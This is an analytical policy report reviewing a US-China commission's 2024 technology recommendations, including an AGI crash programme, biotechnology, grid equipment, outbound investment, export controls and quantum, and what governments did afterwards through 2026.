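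*The Manhattan Trap* (2025), by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, takes the argument further. It starts from the assumption that makes a race attractive, that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. If China's leaders believe this too, they have a strong reason to stop the United States by force before it succeeds. Racing also leaves less time to learn how to control the system. If the United States wins, whoever controls the system could have enough power to threaten American democracy. Supporters could respond that AGI would bring only a modest advantage, but that would also make the case for a crash programme much weaker.

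Katzke and Futerman see this as a trust problem. Each country would be better off if both held back, but only if each could check that the other was doing so. The argument is therefore weakest on verification. Inspectors might be able to count chips and measure a data centre's electricity use, but they would find it much harder to detect a better training method. If China would race whatever the United States did, holding back would give it the lead, so the lack of evidence about China's intentions is a serious weakness in the Commission's case.

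Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to reduce risks from AI, objected to a race to AGI regardless of who was ahead, calling it "a suicide race" in *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project* (2024). He worries that nobody knows how to control AGI, so winning would not make the winner safe. A government project could in principle be more careful than competing companies, since it could order a pause or refuse to use a system that failed its tests. But the Commission asked for speed and did not ask for any of these powers.

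China already officially opposed a race for military dominance. The Commission recounted that a 2021 Chinese paper to the United Nations called on all countries not to use AI to "seek absolute military advantage" or "pursue hegemony". The paper allowed for "legitimate national defense capabilities", and in 2023 China did not support an American-led declaration on responsible military AI. The Commission considered China's engagement on AI safety superficial. China's statements are weak evidence of what it would do, but the two governments had begun talks, and the Commission did not consider how an openly declared race might affect those talks.

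### What happened to the proposal

As of early December 2026, there is no public evidence that Congress has funded a programme to acquire AGI, or that the Pentagon has issued a DX rating for AI. In November 2025, President Trump ordered the creation of a separate programme, the Genesis Mission, described in the order as "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project" (Federal Register, 2025).

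The Genesis Mission has a different purpose, which is to use AI as a tool for science. The law firm Holland & Knight (2025) described a plan to combine federal scientific data, supercomputers and research facilities in one AI platform, which scientists could use to train models, test hypotheses and automate research. Zhang (2026) reported in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* that the Energy Department leads the work and aims to double scientific productivity within a decade. The mission could meet that target without anyone building AGI. Its emphasis on useful applications is closer to what Chessen and Martell wanted, although the mission is far narrower than their plan.

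By July 2026 federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion to 278 Genesis projects, according to *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026). That is about a twentieth of what Chessen and Martell estimated a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project would cost in a single year. Some of the money may have come from other science, though Darío Gil, the under secretary who leads the mission, has disputed reports that the department was diverting research funds to it.

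The Energy Department and its national laboratories grew out of the Manhattan Project, as Trump's order states, so the administration had its own reason to compare Genesis to it. The shared comparison therefore does not show that the Commission inspired Genesis.

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force in October 2026, the week after meeting the leaders of the largest American AI companies, according to CBS News, in *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. Its job is to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, infrastructure operators, consumers and other groups, not to build anything. Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton leads it with three other officials. Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members, according to Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*. Stan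 (2026), in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, reported that it had no budget and no authority in law. It therefore has neither the contracts nor the priority ratings that the Commission wanted.

The name is also misleading. A few days earlier, Trump had signed an order telling agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", so in government documents the phrase no longer means a system smarter than people. The government website *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* says that "America is in a race for Super Intelligence", much like the Commission's language in 2024. The initiatives it lists include a July 2025 order to speed up permits for data centres, a competition for schoolchildren, and Genesis. The permit order resembles the example Helberg gave Reuters, but data centre developers had many reasons of their own to want faster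 permits.

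## What else did it recommend on technology, and what has been done?

Most of the other technology proposals aim either to keep Chinese companies out of sensitive American industries or to keep American technology and money out of China. Congress has written weaker versions of three of them into law. In August 2025 it required annual reports on export licences. The other two measures, on biotechnology and outbound investment, are in the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2026, the annual defence law, which President Trump signed on December 18, 2025. Work on both began before the Commission published its report, so the report deserves limited credit for them.

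| Request | Already in place or under way | Main step afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of Chinese involvement in biotechnology | The House passed the BIOSECURE Act in September 2024 | Limits on federal contracts, grants and loans (December 2025) |
| Import limits on humanoid robots | No import limit | The Commerce Department opened an investigation into robot imports from all countries (September 2025) |
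| Import limits on grid equipment | Congress had barred the Pentagon from buying six Chinese companies' batteries from October 2027 | Congress restricted tax credits for storage projects that rely on Chinese suppliers (July 2025) |
| Wider rules on connected devices | Commerce proposed a rule on vehicles in September 2024 | Commerce issued the final rule, for vehicles only (January 2025) |
| Ban on board seats for China-based investors | The government could review such deals one by one | Trump ordered tighter reviews (February 2025) |
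| Quantum supply-chain plan | Commerce restricted exports of quantum computers in September 2024 | Senators introduced a bill to renew the national quantum programme (January 2026) |
| More staff and data for export controls | Annual budget of $191 million | Congress provided $235 million for fiscal 2026 |
| Licence reports within 30 days | Committees could request licence records | Congress required annual reports (August 2025) |
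| Joint task force on technology controls | Commerce and the Justice Department had run an enforcement "strike force" since 2023 | The Commission asked for a single agency instead (November 2025) |
| Outbound Investment Office | The Treasury issued investment rules in October 2024 | Congress put the restrictions into law and widened them (December 2025) |

### Biotechnology

The Commission recommended requiring Chinese companies and investors to get approval from the Department of Health and Human Services before taking part in biotechnology businesses that operate in the United States. The department would also monitor their involvement afterwards. The proposal covered genetic testing, drug development, and work with universities and state governments. The Commission also asked for federal investment at every stage from basic research to manufacturing.

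The Commission based its case largely on two companies. One of them, BGI, is one of the world's largest gene-sequencing firms and runs China's national gene bank. It had supplied 35 million COVID-19 tests to the United States by August 2020, and it set up testing laboratories in more than 20 countries during the pandemic. The Commission worried that China was gathering genetic data abroad while restricting access to its own.

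By one estimate, WuXi, a group that develops and manufactures drugs for other companies, had helped develop a quarter of the drugs used in the United States. Reuters reported in June 2024 that WuXi AppTec employees and scientists at a Chinese military hospital were co-inventors on at least ten patents for altitude-sickness drugs. That is good evidence of a link to the PLA, but it does not show that WuXi gave the PLA American patients' data or its clients' secrets. The Commission described such access and transfer as "potential".

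Breaking with these companies would be slow. In the trade association survey of 124 American firms, 79 percent had a contract with a Chinese company, and respondents said fully replacing those partners could take up to eight years. More than 90 percent of the 105 firms in another survey expected delays to their drugs if they had to switch. Companies that would pay for the switch have a reason to give long estimates, but the Commission used the same surveys to show how dependent the industry was. If it was right about the dependence, a sudden break could harm patients, and American drug shortages were already near a record high at the time. Federal investment in alternative suppliers would help, although the Commission did not say how long companies should have to switch.

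The version of the BIOSECURE Act that the House passed in September 2024 named BGI and WuXi companies and let existing contracts run until 2032. Commissioner Michael Kuiken has traced the idea to the Commission, but if he is right, the Commission's influence came before the 2024 report.

The final law stops federal agencies from buying equipment or services from "biotechnology companies of concern" and from funding work that uses them. It names no companies, but biotechnology firms on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, which includes BGI, are covered automatically. The White House budget office had until December 18, 2026 to publish a fuller list.

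This is much narrower than the Commission's proposal. A drug company can still use WuXi for work that involves no federal money, and nobody needs the health department's approval. But the government can enforce conditions on its own spending far more easily than it could review every link between a large industry and China.

### Robots and the electricity grid

Among its evidence on humanoid robots, the Commission cited a four-legged robot "dog" that the PLA displayed during a May 2024 exercise with Cambodia. The robot, made by the Chinese company Unitree, carried an assault rifle on its back. Unitree has said it does not sell to the PLA, so the Commission took the episode as a sign of how easily the military can obtain civilian products.

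The proposed import limits would not have covered that robot, because they applied only to humanoids, and they would not have kept any robot out of the PLA's hands. They might have reduced Chinese manufacturers' income, but the Commission noted reports that humanoid robot companies were not yet making commercial sales. A better argument for the limits is that a walking robot with cameras and an internet connection could spy on its surroundings, and that a ban would disrupt least before many businesses depend on the product. At first, it would mainly hurt American researchers who buy cheap Chinese robots for their experiments.

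The case on grid equipment is stronger because much of the equipment was already in use. Large batteries store electricity for the grid, and operators often monitor and control them remotely. Craig Singleton of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, warned that batteries from the Chinese company CATL could expose the grid to spying or sabotage. The Commission also cited the cybersecurity adviser Aon, which found that some battery systems had outdated software and weak security. Aon also found that an attacker who tampered with the controls might start a fire.

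Singleton acknowledged that "it is challenging to ascertain the precise likelihood of such attacks". The Commission's example of a real attack on an energy company was a 2022 ransomware case at India's Tata Power, which did not involve a battery maker's hidden access. The Commission also pointed to the September 2024 explosions of Hezbollah's devices in Lebanon, but those attackers had hidden explosives inside the devices. The evidence supports inspecting equipment at critical sites and cutting its outside connections there, but it is less clear that the evidence justifies a nationwide import ban.

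Such a ban would be expensive. China supplied more than 70 percent of American lithium-ion battery imports by value in 2023, and battery storage made up nearly 60 percent of the new energy projects seeking to connect to the Texas grid. American utilities had bought more than 125 large Chinese transformers since 2020. The Commission did not discuss how its proposed limits on imports of both products might conflict with its request for a large AGI programme, which would need more electricity.

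An import ban would also leave existing equipment in place. At Camp Lejeune, a Marine Corps base in North Carolina, the military disconnected Chinese batteries after members of Congress raised concerns. The Commission recommended nothing similar for civilian sites. Congress's 2025 tax changes are milder than a ban, since a utility can still buy Chinese batteries if it gives up the tax credit.

### Other connected devices

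The Commission wanted Congress to encourage the Commerce Department to extend its planned vehicle rule to industrial machinery, appliances and other connected devices. It focused on cellular modules, the components that connect such devices to the internet. Three Chinese companies held about half the world market in early 2024. The largest, Quectel, said its customers owned their data and that the company had no access to it.

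The proposal was very broad, covering any device that contained Chinese technology and that someone could service or update "remotely or through physical updates". That could include a washing machine that gets new software only when a technician visits. A rule limited to modules, or to devices in hospitals and power stations, would have addressed the main danger at a lower cost.

Commerce's final vehicle rule bans certain Chinese and Russian software from the 2027 model year and hardware from the 2030 model year. The department proposed the rule two months before the Commission's report, so only an extension to other products could count as a response to the recommendation. Some restrictions have come from other agencies. For example, the Federal Communications Commission stopped approving new models of foreign-made drones in December 2025.

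The vehicle rule depends on a 2019 executive order, which a later president could revoke. The Commission asked Congress to put the order's powers into law, so that disputes about its legal status would not delay new rules.

### Investment in both directions

The Commission argued that a board seat lets a foreign investor see a start-up's plans and technology. It asked Congress to ban China-based investors from holding such seats in "strategic technology sectors" and to end their right to receive inside information. The Commission gave little evidence of harm. Its closest example was QLB Biotherapeutics, a Chinese firm that oversees a start-up incubator in Boston and aims to invest in the companies there and acquire rights to their treatments.

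A 2018 law already lets the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government departments, review even small investments that come with a board seat at a company with critical technology. CFIUS can impose conditions on a deal or refer it to the president, who can block it. A ban would be simpler and would catch deals that escape review, but it would cut off money for start-ups even where the risk is small. A ban might also be easy to avoid, since a fund based in Singapore can invest Chinese money without being "China-based".

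The Commission also recommended an Outbound Investment Office with its own staff and budget. The office would ban American investment in sensitive technologies in China, expand the list of banned technologies until it matched export controls, and collect information on investments that remained legal, including passive ones.

CSET researchers had found American investors involved in at least $40.2 billion of announced investments in 251 Chinese AI companies, though they could not tell how much of the money was American. China can replace much of that money. One state-backed chip fund raised $47.5 billion in 2024. American investors' advice and business contacts are harder to replace, which is the best reason to restrict direct investments. This reason applies much less to buying a few shares on a stock exchange.

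The Treasury's rules, which took effect in January 2025, covered chips, AI and quantum technology. The defence law added hypersonic systems and high-performance computing, and gave the Treasury until March 2027 to write new regulations. The law keeps the Treasury in charge instead of creating a separate office, and exempts publicly traded shares. Biotechnology and batteries, two of the four technologies in Chapter 3, are not covered.

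### Export controls and the missing cloud proposal

The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the Commerce Department's export controls, has to follow complicated technology and catch smugglers around the world. The Commission asked for more in-house experts and enforcement agents, better data, and closer work with the national laboratories. It cited a *New York Times* report that illicit traders in China and elsewhere had shipped an estimated $4 billion worth of restricted chips to Russia since its invasion of Ukraine.

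Congress has since increased the bureau's budget by about 23 percent. This matches what the Commission requested more closely than most of the other outcomes do, though more money does not guarantee that the bureau can hire the specialists it needs.

The Commission also asked for a report to Congress within 30 days whenever the bureau approved a sale to a company on the Entity List. The report would come too late to stop that approval, but soon enough for lawmakers to question the next one. The reports might take up scarce staff time at the bureau, and companies would worry about leaks of confidential sales information, though the Commission proposed keeping the existing limits on disclosure. Congress chose annual reports instead, which are less of a burden, but lawmakers may learn about a sale long after the goods have left.

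The proposed joint task force would have brought together five departments and the intelligence agencies to judge whether controls were working and suggest new ones. It would have reported to the national security adviser and had its own staff.

None of the Commission's 32 recommendations, including the six in Chapter 3, directly addresses remote access to restricted chips, the cloud loophole that chapter described. The task force came closest, because it could have recommended "new authorities" of any kind.

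In September 2024 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the Commerce Department require a licence for remote use of a controlled chip, as it does for an export. The Commission finished updating its report a month later and could have endorsed the bill, but did not. It devoted one of its six recommendations to board seats instead, though it had much less evidence on that issue. The House passed a new version of the bill in January 2026. In November 2026 Washington extended controls to overseas data centres, which addressed part of the remote access problem.

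### Quantum technology

On quantum technology, the Commission wanted the United States, alone or with partners, to "vertically integrate" development and sales, which means controlling the steps from components to finished products. It also wanted federal investment at each step, and it wanted the White House science office to draw up a supply-chain roadmap so that investment rules and research funding would work together.

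The roadmap is easy to defend because quantum computers need unusual parts, including refrigerators that cool them to just above absolute zero. The Commission found that companies in allied countries make many of these parts. A survey of 47 people in the American supply chain produced a long list of possible shortages, from helium-3 gas to special cables.

Vertical integration is riskier because engineers are still testing several designs that need very different parts, so the government could spend heavily on suppliers for a design that fails. For a similar reason, Edward Parker of RAND wanted export controls to focus on systems with real military uses.

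The Commission also had trouble keeping up with policy. In Chapter 3 it described the worldwide controls on quantum computers and components that Commerce introduced in September 2024, but said they had come too late for a full analysis. At the end of the chapter it still wrote that American quantum controls mainly targeted particular Chinese organisations.

### What the Commission asked for next

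The Commission's next annual report, in November 2025, had 28 recommendations, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tightening Export Controls Among Recommendations of Annual China Report*. It filled some gaps in the 2024 list, most clearly on cloud computing. According to its *Recommendations* web page, the Commission asked Congress to replace the sale of certain advanced chips with a "rent" model, under which Chinese customers could use chips above a set performance level only through the cloud. Cloud providers would have to check who their customers were and report suspicious activity.

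In one year, cloud computing had gone from a way around export controls to a way of enforcing them. An American provider can cut off a customer, whereas nobody can switch off a chip already in a Chinese data centre unless it has special technology built in. But a Chinese company that trains a model on rented chips can keep the model after losing access, so renting gives Washington more control over the hardware than over what customers make with it. The following month, the government instead approved sales of Nvidia's second-most advanced chip.

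The Commission now wanted a single body to run export controls and sanctions, instead of a task force on technology controls. The new body would combine offices from the Commerce, Treasury, State and Defense departments, and have its own powers to investigate and punish violations. The Commission argued that the existing division of work made it hard to hold anyone responsible. It admitted that the merger would probably take several years, so it proposed more immediate help for the export-control bureau, including an intelligence unit and rewards for whistleblowers.

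The Commission again called for a ban on importing remotely monitored energy storage. This time it also wanted utilities to identify the Chinese parts in their most important systems, and either stop installing them or reduce the risk they pose. That would cover equipment already in the grid, which the 2024 proposal did not.

The Commission asked for a task force to investigate unfairly cheap Chinese robot imports and set security standards for autonomous machines in critical infrastructure. This plan was broader than the 2024 import limits and covered more than humanoid robots.

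On quantum technology, the Commission set a national goal called "Quantum First" for 2030, emphasizing codebreaking and encryption, drug discovery and new materials. It said it "presumes" that China is racing to build a computer that can break encryption and is probably hiding its most advanced work. Such secrecy is plausible, but it would make the claim very hard to check. In 2024, Parker thought quantum codebreaking was unlikely before 2030.

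None of the ten key recommendations the Commission published in 2025 mentions AGI, but one is classified, and the Commission says only that it concerns "U.S.-China advanced technology competition".

The November 2026 report moved further toward AI and data. The topics listed for the Commission's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) include the AI stack, "turning data into assets and ammunition", undersea competition and commodity markets. Radio Free Asia named AI, chips and data security as the report's main themes.
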